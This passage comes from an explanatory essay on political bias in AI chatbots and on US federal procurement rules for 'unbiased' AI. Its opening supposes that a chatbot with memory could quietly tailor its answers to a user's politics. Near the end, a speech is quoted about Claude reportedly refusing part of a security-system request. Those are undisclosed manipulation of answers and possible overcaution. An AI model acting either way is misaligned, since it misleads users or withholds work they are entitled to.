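In Hall's example, people know which chatbot they have picked, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations could make the same adjustment without telling anyone. The Post's test used no personalisation, so it could not have detected this, and neither could any other outside test that sends the same question from a blank account.

### The federal purchasing rules

On 23 July 2025, without waiting for customers to sort the matter out, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which sets two conditions for LLMs that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, explains them to agencies. The first is "truth-seeking", which requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical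 accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

That exception would suit Cowen because it lets users request a partisan speech or the strongest case for either side. The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further, so even a strong slant would not breach the neutrality principle if the model picked it up from internet text. It might still breach the first principle if it made factual answers wrong.

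The memo relies mostly on paperwork. It requires agencies to put both principles into new LLM contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must provide a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and evaluation, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of political bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo does not forbid agencies to buy any particular model. The memo exempts national security systems and free open-source models, and it will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It only encourages agencies to apply the guidance to image generators, which caused the 2024 scandal, where practicable.

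There is a reasonable case for this. A government that pays for a tool may ask how it works, and a very large customer can get answers that an individual cannot. Gemini's users needed trick prompts to see the words Google's software had added to their requests, but an agency can now ask for the system prompt. Unlike market pressure, the rule also applies to a slant that most customers haven't noticed.

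The main objection is that the buyer is a government run by one political party. Brookings warns that pressure to please officials by leaning conservative would be "an alarming development" and would undermine trust in chatbots. The order does not call for a conservative slant, but somebody has to decide which answers are neutral, and agencies report to the president. Companies therefore have an incentive to guess what the administration wants to hear.

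That worry became more concrete when the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a standard contract clause in March 2026 and revised it in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that the revision relaxed most of the original terms but tightened those on bias. The June version required contractors to "ensure" compliance, rather than only make "commercial efforts" to comply. It also stopped naming diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of forbidden dogma, and banned manipulation that favours "ideological dogma" in general.

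The June draft also let the government test a model without warning and keep its benchmarks secret unless it took action against the contractor. A contractor that lost its contract over bias could have to pay part of the cost of removing the system. More neutral wording is an improvement, but a secret test of a vague standard gives officials a lot of discretion. The disagreement between the Stanford and Post results on DeepSeek shows how much could depend on the choice of benchmark.

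Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of GSA's revised draft AI clause, including its principles on bias (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then issued a version that incorporated some of the comments, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

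None of this requires a company to change its public chatbot. The memo lists system instructions that customers can add on top of a model's own, so a vendor could give agencies a neutral version and leave the defaults unchanged for everyone else.

Vice President JD Vance wants to go further. In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, he said that the creators of virtually every powerful model were "extremely progressive in their politics", with the "possible exception" of Musk, and that without accountability they would embed their worldview in every answer. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) also quotes his example, in which Claude rewrote a homeowner's security system so it could not report an intruder's race or gender. According to Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, news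 reports gave no further detail, so it is hard to tell what the homeowner asked for or whether a follow-up request would have fixed the problem.

Vance is right that most leading models have leaned left in tests, but that alone doesn't show that their creators put their own politics into them. His exception for Musk is also strange, because the July 2025 changes to Grok are the best-documented case of an owner pushing a chatbot's politics in a chosen direction. Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, calls Musk "the one guy who's been caught doing it". Vance's description would include Google, whose model came closest to balance in the Post's test.

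Vance called on Congress to pass free-speech protections for the AI era, and warned that without them the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship problem in American history. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, so any such law would have to pass a Congress led by Democrats.
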